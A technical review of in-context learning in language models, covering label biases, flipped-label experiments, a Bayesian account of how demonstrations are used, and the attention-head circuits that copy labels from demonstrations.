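Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. It can make a model less accurate with one example than with none. On a dataset with 14 topics, GPT-3's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and the researchers attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's class. The same bias appears when the answer can be any word. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, although one of those answers was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

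Later work suggests that the bias persists but weakens in stronger models. *BiasICL* (2025) gave vision-language models labelled medical images and found that they diagnosed disease more often as the share of positive examples rose. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured the bias in a sentiment test with four examples and found that it was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models.

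Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative when the prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative one. Liu reports a more extreme case in a model the paper doesn't name. When seven demonstrations had the wrong label, a single correctly labelled one at the end raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration had no effect at the start.

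Liu suggests adding a correctly labelled example at the end of a prompt as a simple defence. But the 100% result again covers only one class. A model that switched from always answering "cat" to always answering "dog" would produce it too, so the defence needs testing on both. Gao and Gao found attention heads that lower the score of the most recently seen label, which gives models some internal protection against recency bias.

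Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. On the dataset with 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two classes were equally common. This bias occurs even without demonstrations, whereas the other two depend on the labels in the prompt.

More recent evidence suggests that frequency does not explain such preferences. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. With "circle" and "square" as labels, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions, although the labels' counts in the prompt differed by at most one. With "strong" and "weak",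 all five models worked properly.

In 33 of the 45 cases where a model collapsed onto one label, the model had already preferred that label before seeing any demonstrations. Word frequency predicted the label in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The preference therefore seems specific to the model and the word.

All three biases push every test input toward the same label, while neighbour copying pushes different inputs toward different labels because they have different neighbours. Guo and Yuan therefore check whether the margin changes from one test input to the next. Accuracy can't distinguish a complete collapse to one label from random guessing, because both score about 50% on a balanced two-class test.

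Alternating the labels is not a reliable way to avoid these biases, because models may continue the alternation. When Liu arranged the labels as cat, dog, cat, dog and so on, Pythia models with at least a billion parameters scored 72 to 81 points lower than with shuffled labels. Liu normally scored only descriptions of dogs, and the last label was "dog", so recency bias should have helped. Continuing the pattern would give "cat", the wrong answer. Guo and Yuan also found that adding one more example to an alternating prompt could shift the answers in the opposite direction to both recency and majority bias.

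### How much of the benefit comes from the label set

Label-set restriction also accounts for much of what demonstrations do well. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, compared answers with and without five demonstrations, using nine classification datasets and four instruction-tuned models: two versions of GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They divided the improvement into three parts:

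- **Label space:** the model stops giving answers outside the permitted classes, such as "neutral" when the choice is between positive and negative.
- **Format:** the model stops using wordings that the scoring program can't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment".
- **Discrimination:** the model already gave a usable answer but now chooses the right class more often.

The first two parts were positive for every model and dataset. Discrimination was unstable, and on every dataset at least one model got worse at it. This way of counting may understate how much demonstrations improve discrimination, because an answer that changes from "neutral" to a correct "positive" counts entirely toward label space. Still, an instruction listing the permitted labels worked about as well as demonstrations for all models except Llama-2, and adding demonstrations to that instruction brought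 little further benefit.

When Long and colleagues gave the demonstrations wrong labels, the models became worse at discriminating between labels but kept to the label set just as well. This helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced performance so little.

They also drew all five demonstrations from a single class, or only from classes other than the correct one. Both choices produced fewer usable answers than mixed demonstrations did. Chat models therefore don't always limit their answers to the labels shown, unlike Liu's base models, which nearly always repeated a unanimous label. Demonstrations from the wrong classes lowered accuracy, especially when they were similar to the test input. The extra loss suggests neighbour copying, because the labels were equally unhelpful whether or not the demonstrations were similar.

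A single example can still disrupt an instruction-tuned model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five such models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini collapsed to a single answer after one example. Its F1 score was 0.51 with no examples and 0.81 with fifteen, so the model could do the task. The label of the single example did not significantly affect Mistral-7B.

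The scores can't confirm that Phi-4-mini was repeating the one label it had seen, because any constant answer gets the same score on a balanced three-class test. The collapse also continued with three examples, one from each class. Recency bias or a preference for one of the label words could explain that, but a lone label or a majority label could not. The model did not collapse on the two other datasets, so one-shot prompts don't generally cause this behavior.

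### Whether the results contradict a Bayesian account

Liu presents the nonsense-label result as inconsistent with the theory of Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In this theory, each training document follows a hidden concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model trained on such documents learns to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it weighs the concepts by how well they explain the demonstrations:

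P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept).

Liu accepts elsewhere in the paper that, on this theory, identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes. The unanimous prompts therefore don't necessarily contradict the theory. But Liu thinks the drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight suggests a threshold rather than a smooth change of belief.

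A simple calculation shows that Bayesian inference can produce such a jump. Compare the rule "name the animal" with the rule "always write cat", and allow each a 5% chance of error per label. Suppose four of the eight descriptions are of dogs. If all eight labels are "cat", the naming rule needs four errors and the constant rule needs none. This multiplies the odds in favour of the constant rule by

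(0.95 / 0.05)⁴ = 19⁴ ≈ 130,000.

If one of the dogs is correctly labelled "dog", the naming rule needs three errors and the constant rule needs one, so the factor is only 19² = 361. A learner that initially considered the constant rule a thousand times less likely would now give it a probability of about 27%. If that dog were labelled "cat" instead, making eight "cat" labels, the probability would be about 99%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) likewise fitted a Bayesian model to language models' behaviour and found that it predicts sudden shifts as examples accumulate.

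The calculation depends on what the eight descriptions were. If all of them described cats, the labels would be correct and both rules would fit them without errors. The odds wouldn't change, and a learner that expected to name the animal should still recognise a dog, so an accuracy of 0% would be much harder to explain. Liu's paper doesn't print the descriptions. It calls the comparison prompts "correct-label" in one place and balanced in another. The first term suggests, but doesn't establish, that the unanimous prompts contained wrong labels.

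Liu's argument from nonsense labels is weaker. Liu claims that words such as "vex" and "orb" match no concept from training, so a Bayesian model should disregard them and return to sensible answers. However, the proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the prompt's concept occurred in training, so it makes no prediction for other cases. In their simulation, small models failed when the prompts used unseen concepts. Nonsense labels also give information about the format. After eight lines that each end in a meaningless word, it is reasonable to predict that the ninth will too.

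The effect of order is better evidence against a simple Bayesian account. If a learner treats the demonstrations as independent examples of one task, rearranging them shouldn't change its conclusion. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests the Bayesian view using a condition that any such learner must meet. Liu's single correct demonstration changed everything when it came last and nothing when it came first, which is incompatible with this kind of learner.

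Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't require the model to ignore order, though, because order carries information in the documents it trains on. In their simulation, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Liu's behavioural results are therefore evidence against a learner that ignores order, but not against Bayesian accounts in general. Liu also argues from signs that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

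### Tests that separate the behaviours

The different behaviours often lead to the same answer, which is sometimes correct. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) notes that with five demonstrations and only four possible labels, a model can be right simply by picking a label from the prompt. It therefore also tests the model with the correct answer left out of the demonstrations.

The table applies this idea and three other changes to the prompt. Each row assumes that the model has only one behaviour. Real models may combine several, so measuring how far the margin moves is better than only counting changed answers. The labels should not strictly alternate, and a run without demonstrations can reveal a preference for one of the label words.

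| Change to the prompt | Neighbour copying | Label-set restriction | Majority bias | Recency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels of the most similar demonstration and a dissimilar one, neither of them last | The answer follows the similar demonstration's new label | No change | No change | No change |
| Relabel dissimilar demonstrations so that a different label is most common, leaving the last one alone | No change | No change | The answer moves toward the new majority label | No change |
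| Move a dissimilar demonstration with a different label to the end | No change | No change | No change | The answer moves toward that label |
| Use only dissimilar demonstrations, with equally common labels, and leave out the correct label | The correct label stays available | The correct label loses probability to all the labels shown | No label gains an advantage | The answer moves toward the last label |

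## The pull of the label word's own meaning

Label words usually have meanings that a model learned in training. A model trained on many articles about hoaxes already associates certain kinds of text with the word "fake", so it may label a news item correctly without using the demonstrations. The word-meaning prior is the influence of this ordinary meaning on the model's answer. It works against copying when a demonstration has the wrong label, because it favors a different answer from the one shown.

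Experimenters change the labels to separate the influence of a label word's meaning from that of the demonstrations. Flipped labels make the two conflict. If the labels are unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", the model can rely only on the demonstrations.

### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tried both changes on OpenAI and Google models, ranging from about 350 million parameters to 540 billion for PaLM, a Google model. They gave the models 16 demonstrations per class. In the flipped-label test, they scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score well below 50% on a two-class task.

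OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels in its prompt. Its average accuracy was 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when every label was flipped. With flipped labels, the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no further than chance, and that of small models stayed fairly flat. Model size also mattered when "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels, with small models losing much more accuracy than large ones. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding the meaning of a label is an emergent ability, one that appears only in sufficiently large models.

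*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on base and chat models with 16 demonstrations, and again the larger models changed their answers more. The paper describes this as sensitivity to noise. Whether following flipped labels is an ability or a weakness depends on whether the prompt's writer flipped them on purpose.

The 50% line may make the change look more sudden than it is. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 50% under flipped labels has changed many of its answers, so the demonstrations do affect it. It may also be giving the same label to every input.

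Zhao, Ye and colleagues found that on tasks the models recognised, larger models repeated a single wrong label less often than smaller ones. This also seems to conflict with the flipped-label results, but the prompts were different. Flipped labels all support the same rule, while one mislabelled copy of the test input is an exception to whatever rule the other demonstrations follow. A model that is good at picking up the rule would follow the flipped labels but not repeat the single wrong one.

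### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which demonstrations can help. In task recognition, the model works out from the texts and labels what kind of task it faces, then relies on what it learned in pretraining. It makes no use of which text goes with which label, so

P(label | test text, labelled pairs) = P(label | test text, the texts, the labels).

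In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs. The word-meaning prior depends on task recognition, because the meaning of "fake" helps little until the model has identified the task as judging news.

Pan and colleagues tried to measure recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested recognition with random labels. To test learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removed any description of the task. Even these labels were not neutral ("0" leaned towards negative), so they randomly reassigned them to the classes for every test input.

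Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight randomly labeled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the correct natural words. The rise was steeper for classifying sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

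The distinction is useful, but neither test isolates what it is supposed to measure. A model that learns from the demonstrated pairs will also learn from wrong ones, so random labels should harm it more as it gets better at learning. Accuracy with random labels could then stay flat as models grow, even if recognition improves, because the growing harm offsets the improvement. With abstract labels, a model could do well by only copying the label of the most similar demonstration. Pan and colleagues also point out that a model might translate abstract labels back into concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

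Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognizing a familiar task from the examples and learning a task from them compete during pretraining. In-context learning was worse when this competition was stronger. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

### Splitting the margin in two

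Gao and Gao separated the two influences by measuring the margin instead of accuracy. They wrote each twelve-demonstration prompt in two versions, one with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and one with those labels swapped. In both versions, they counted the label that fit the demonstrations as correct, so in the swapped version the correct label for a sentence about a dog was "food".

Following the demonstrations raises both margins. Following the meaning of the words raises the margin with natural labels and lowers the one with flipped labels. If R stands for the first influence and P for the second, then

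natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P.

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with flipped ones, which gives

R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87

P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52.

The two influences are almost equally strong, so they nearly cancel when the labels are flipped. The remaining margin of 0.35 nats is a preference of about 1.4 to 1 for the demonstrated label, compared with more than 200 to 1 when the labels are natural. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave similar values. Across all three models, R was between 2.7 and 2.9 nats and P was between 2.2 and 2.7.

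The next table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3 base model, in nats except for the last row.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| P/R | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

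Both influences grow with size, but R grows faster. It is 3.6 times as large in the 8B model as in the 0.6B model, while P is 2.6 times as large. The demonstrations move even the smallest model's margin by about one nat, but its flipped margin is close to zero because the meaning of the words moves it equally far the other way. In this model family, at least, the ability that Wei and colleagues called emergent looks like a gradual change in the relative strength of the two influences, which shows up in accuracy only once the demonstrations outweigh the meaning of the words.

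P includes more than the preference a model would have without demonstrations, because the demonstrations also help the model recognise the task. This may strengthen the effect of the label's meaning even when the labels contradict it. R also depends on the label words. Qwen3-4B's margin was 1.62 nats with "foo" and "bar" as labels, compared with an R of 2.87 nats with meaningful words. Gao and Gao trace this difference to additional attention heads that help copy meaningful words. Nonsense labels therefore remove the prior but also seem to weaken the model's use of the demonstrations.

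The series covers one model family and four easy distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad sentiment. The ratio could easily differ for a harder judgement, such as whether a news item is fake.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. The tuned models were better at learning a mapping from demonstrations. With unrelated labels, tuning improved the 8B model's performance by 9.6 percentage points. But when all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, whereas untuned PaLM went as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning strengthens both learning from demonstrations and reliance on the label words' own meanings, but strengthens the reliance more. This would make sense for Flan-PaLM, which was tuned on tasks with natural-language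 labels.

Gao and Gao similarly expected tuning to raise P in Qwen3-4B and leave R about the same. Instead, both rose to roughly two and a half times their earlier values, R to 7.30 nats and P to 6.75. The ratio P/R was 0.92, compared with 0.88 in the base model. Multiplying every margin by the same number would make the model more confident without changing which label it prefers on any prompt, and on average tuning came close to doing this. The flipped margin was still slightly positive, at 7.30 − 6.75 = 0.55 nats.

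Both influences grow in the two studies, but Gao and Gao's result gives little support to the idea that the prior grows much more. Each study covered a single model family, and the tuning methods were years apart, so there may be no general answer.

### Whether small models can follow flipped labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reaches a much stronger conclusion, that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot adopt flipped labels from a few demonstrations. It covers eight models and eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

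This rate gives no information about language models, because it would be zero for any model, whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly, ignored them or answered at random. The definition counts an override only when a prediction equals both the true label and its flipped counterpart. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG, and no answer can be both.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the same paper reports on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, when all the demonstrations have flipped labels.

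| Model | No demonstrations | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

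With two classes, any answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels on 52.6% of the SST-2 reviews. On the longer IMDB reviews, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 48.4%, which means it followed the flipped labels on 51.6% of them. The base model followed them on 62.6% of the SST-2 reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that small models can't flip their labels. Accuracy was also still falling when the experiment stopped at eight demonstrations, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used for two classes.

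The prompts also kept their original instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG. A model that still called good reviews POS was following this instruction, so the flipped labels conflicted with an explicit request as well as with the meaning of the words.

The tasks with more than two classes fit the paper's conclusion better. For news topics, the flipped demonstrations gave each of the four categories the next one's label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the original labels fell from 76.0% without demonstrations to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the new labels, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and about 35% matched neither. The demonstrations disrupted the old mapping without teaching the new one, possibly because eight examples supply only about two per category. The paper doesn't test whether more would help.

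Its account of correct demonstrations is also doubtful. The paper argues that they refine what the model would have answered anyway, and on SST-2 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 89.8% of the answers it gave without demonstrations. But on a dataset of duplicate questions, where correct demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, it kept only 34.9%. The paper treats this as continued dependence on the prior, although the model changed most of its answers.

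Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can pick up flipped labels. They tested seven models. Some were transformers, the usual design for language models, and others were built partly or wholly on state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. They swapped the labels consistently in the demonstrations and scored the answers by the swapped labels. All seven models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the transformers gained most as the number of examples grew.

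A model can gain accuracy on flipped labels and still follow the words' ordinary meaning most of the time. For example, a model that is right on 80% of the inputs without demonstrations starts at 20% when scored against the flipped labels. A gain of 25 points brings it to 45%, so it still answers by the ordinary meaning on 55% of the inputs. Even so, the gains are inconsistent with the view that small models ignore flipped labels.

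### How many flipped examples it takes

If R grows with the number of demonstrations and P doesn't, R should eventually outweigh P. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked for this in LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A language model predicts each token of a prompt, including the labels in the demonstrations, from the tokens before it. Kossen and colleagues could therefore use a single pass through a long prompt to measure how well the model predicted after any number of examples, from zero up to the limit of its context.

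Their results contradict the idea that models ignore the labels in the prompt. When they randomised the labels, predictions almost always got worse on tasks the model could otherwise do, although sometimes only the probabilities changed and accuracy stayed the same. They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, identifying which of two researchers had written a private message, and nearly all the models did better than chance.

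With flipped labels, the models learned the new rule well enough to beat guessing, but they remained less certain than with the original labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. The gap levelled off as they added examples but was still there when the context was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples. The models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the original labels but faster than the flipped ones, as one would expect if the words' meanings help with the original labels and hinder with the flipped ones.

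Kossen and colleagues conclude that the prior has a permanent effect. They dispute both of Wei and colleagues' main claims, that large models can override the prior and that small models do not change their predictions. For large models, much of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues ask whether the demonstrated label becomes the more probable one, while Kossen and colleagues ask whether the model becomes as confident in that label as it would be in the natural one. In Gao and Gao's terms, the first test requires R to exceed P, and the second requires P to become negligible. Qwen3-8B passes the first test and fails the second, with margins of 1.05 and 6.74 nats.

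Kossen and colleagues also changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of examples with original and flipped labels, the models favoured whichever rule came second. This differs from recency bias, which is a preference for the recent labels themselves. A few flipped examples may therefore affect predictions more near the end of a prompt than near the start.

Bigelow and colleagues offer a formula for when the answer should switch. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, the ordinary meaning and the demonstrated rule. If N is the number of demonstrations, the log-odds in favour of the demonstrated rule are

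b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting point, which is negative when the model initially favours the ordinary meaning. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. The two hypotheses are equally likely when the expression is zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without demonstrations, the model gives the flipped label a probability of about 2%. This rises to 24% with 8 demonstrations, 50% with 16 and 84% with 32. A researcher who stopped at 8 would conclude that the model can't flip its labels. If b were −6, the probability would reach 50% at 36 demonstrations, so making the prior 50% stronger more than doubles the number needed.

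Most of their tests asked models to take on a persona, and the models switched within 128 examples. They also tested sentiment in financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. Here they varied both the number of demonstrations and the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations and in effect changes b. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the observed probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fit. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona.

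The fit is good, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated b, γ and α from the same task, so the formula can't predict how many examples a new pair of label words will need. It also implies that enough demonstrations will always override the words' usual meaning, whereas Kossen and colleagues saw the effect of demonstrations level off. The growth in the formula slows as examples are added, which can look like a plateau over a short range, and the older models in Kossen and colleagues' study couldn't fit more examples in their context windows. Flipped-label tests with many hundreds of examples would help decide between the two accounts.

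### Newer and stronger models

A search in December 2026 found no flipped-label test on the strongest models of that year. The largest-scale published results are still those of Wei and colleagues from 2023, and Gao and Gao's series stops at 8 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues' experiment with exchanged labels reached 70 billion, but its examples were the nearest neighbours of each text, which makes copying more likely.

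The falling ratio of P to R suggests that a stronger model would follow flipped labels more readily, but this evidence comes from only four sizes of one model family, and recent work still reports difficulties with flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompting alone did badly, and fine-tuning helped considerably, especially when the fine-tuned model also had examples in its prompt. Many of the newest models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might notice the swap and then either adopt the new rule or treat it as a mistake, and a margin measured at the label slot would not predict which.

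## How the copying happens inside the network

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds to that list using two kinds of component. An MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one token at a time, while an attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. The head chooses where to read by comparing a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at every token so far. It turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, then copies in the weighted average of the "values" at those tokens. Information from the demonstrations can therefore reach the empty label slot only through attention heads, so research on copying concentrates on them.

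Researchers use two kinds of experiment to identify which heads matter. In an ablation, they switch a head off by replacing its output with zero or with its average output, which shows whether the model needs that head. In activation patching, they run two matched prompts, such as two that differ in one label, and copy an internal activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes as though the prompt itself had changed, that activation carried the difference between the prompts and was enough to change the answer.

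### Induction heads

The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head. If "Marie" appears again in a text that has mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head finds the earlier "Marie", reads the word after it and makes "Curie" more probable. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the previous token was. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this narrow behaviour, written [A][B] … [A] → [B], and argues that they also play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones.

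Ablation experiments support this for simple sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

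Literal matching can't explain how a model classifies text, though. In a prompt that puts an arrow before each label, the last arrow matches all the earlier ones equally well. A head that matched only the arrow would promote each label in proportion to how often it had appeared. This would produce label-set restriction and majority bias, but the answer would be the same for every test input. For the answer to depend on the input, the match has to involve the text before the arrow.

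### Label words as collection points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the information in this text collects in the label words. They studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets, mostly with one demonstration per class. In the early layers, information flowed mainly from each demonstration's text into its label word, and in the later layers mainly from the label words to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

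To test the first half of this, they blocked attention from the label words to all earlier text. Doing so in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for random other words instead, made little difference. To test the second half, they checked whether the model output the label whose word received more attention from the end of the prompt. In the later layers, attention predicted the output with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

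That figure is only a correlation, and the blocking experiment measured how often answers stayed the same, not how often they were right. Better support comes from a practical test in which Wang and colleagues replaced the full demonstrations with precomputed internal states for the label words. The models ran about 1.8 times as fast with only a small loss of performance, so most of what the model uses from a demonstration must be in or near its label word by then.

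### False induction heads

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the attention heads that make a model follow wrong labels. They gave models up to 40 demonstrations from 14 classification datasets, with the labels either all correct or all flipped. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with flipped labels than with correct ones. On datasets with more than two classes, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the flipped rule required, so it was following the labels and not just confused by them.

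They then used the logit lens to read off an answer after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and flipped labels. The two diverged at a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on nearly all the datasets, and accuracy with flipped labels fell from there on. Stopping GPT-J after 16 layers raised its accuracy with flipped labels from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by less than 2 points. Removing only the attention heads in the later layers worked almost as well, while removing only the MLPs did almost nothing. The larger GPT-NeoX, however, gained less than a point from stopping early and nothing from removing its later attention heads.

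Halawi's group interpreted this as the model reaching the right answer and then overthinking it. They traced the effect to attention heads in the late layers, which they call false induction heads. These heads attend to the label words in earlier demonstrations, especially those that follow texts of the same class as the test input, and make those labels more probable. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and flipped labels and had a negligible effect when the labels were correct.

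A head that behaves this way would copy correct labels just as readily, even though its name suggests a fault. Removing it probably has little effect when the labels are correct, because the model can also get the right answer from the meaning of the label words. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related process in sums where every answer in the prompt is off by one. The model first works out the ordinary sum and then applies a correction inferred from the examples, as the prompt requires.

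### Encode, merge, retrieve and copy

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) combined these pieces into a three-step sequence in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They tested it on Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, usually with four demonstrations.

1. **Encode:** the model gathers the meaning of each text at the token just before its label, such as a colon or an arrow.
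2. **Merge:** attention heads copy that meaning into the label word, which then holds both the text and the label.
3. **Retrieve and copy:** heads at the end of the prompt find label words whose stored text resembles the test input, and copy their labels into the empty slot.

The merging step works the same way whether or not the label is correct. When Cho's team replaced correct labels with wrong ones, almost the same number of heads carried the text into the label word.

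The retrieval step is imprecise. More than half of the heads that read the label words copied from all of them more or less at random, without favouring labels of the right class. Cho and colleagues see this as a cause of majority bias. It would also help explain label-set restriction, because such heads promote every label in the prompt and no others.

To test this sequence, researchers cut the attention links that each step needs. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Cutting the links that gather the texts lowered accuracy by about 30 points. Cutting the links from the label words to the end of the prompt lowered it by 10.2 points, and cutting the link used for merging lowered it by only 3.4. Cutting the same number of random links across all layers never lowered accuracy by as much as 2 points.

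The small loss from the merging link is a problem for the account as stated. One explanation is that label words can take information directly from the words of their own sentence, without going through the arrow. Even after the loss of 10.2 points, the model was more accurate than it was without demonstrations, so the demonstrations must also help in some other way. The researchers acknowledge such bypasses and suggest several. In one, the model has already computed an answer for each demonstration at the token just before its label, and the last token of the prompt copies those answers directly.

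### The circuit on one prompt

Gao and Gao describe the steps in more detail, for three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A prompt of the kind they studied might read:

```
The soup needs a little more salt -> foo
What a lovely, moving concert -> bar
I could happily read this novel again -> bar
The bread comes out of the oven at noon -> foo
The carrots go in last ->
```

The sentences labelled "foo" are about food and those labelled "bar" are praise, so the right answer is "foo".

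**Storing the demonstrations.** About twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the label word that follows it. The label word then holds that class as its key and the label itself as its value. In the example, the first and fourth label words hold something like "food" as their key and "foo" as their value.

To show that the key and the value are separate, the researchers changed one at a time in Qwen3-4B. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt moved the margin by −7.18 nats, and patching only the values at the label words in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that change. In the eight heads that matched classes most sharply, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats and patching the keys moved it by +0.56. The researchers then kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, which moved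 the margin by −2.87 nats. This effect came through the keys. In the same eight heads, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats and patching the values moved it by +0.10.

At the last arrow, the model works out the class of the test sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two attention heads do much of this. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare that class with the stored keys and copy the values where they match. In the example, they would attend mostly to the first and fourth label words and copy "foo". Part of what they copy affects the word's probability directly, and heads and MLPs in the last few layers turn the rest into a higher probability for the word.

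**Opening the gate.** A reader's attention weights must add up to one even when there is nothing useful to read. Readers then put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. If n of the N label words match the test sentence, the share of a reader's attention that goes to them is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S),

where L is the reader's score for a matching label word, S is its score for the sink, label words that don't match score zero, and r stands for all the other tokens.

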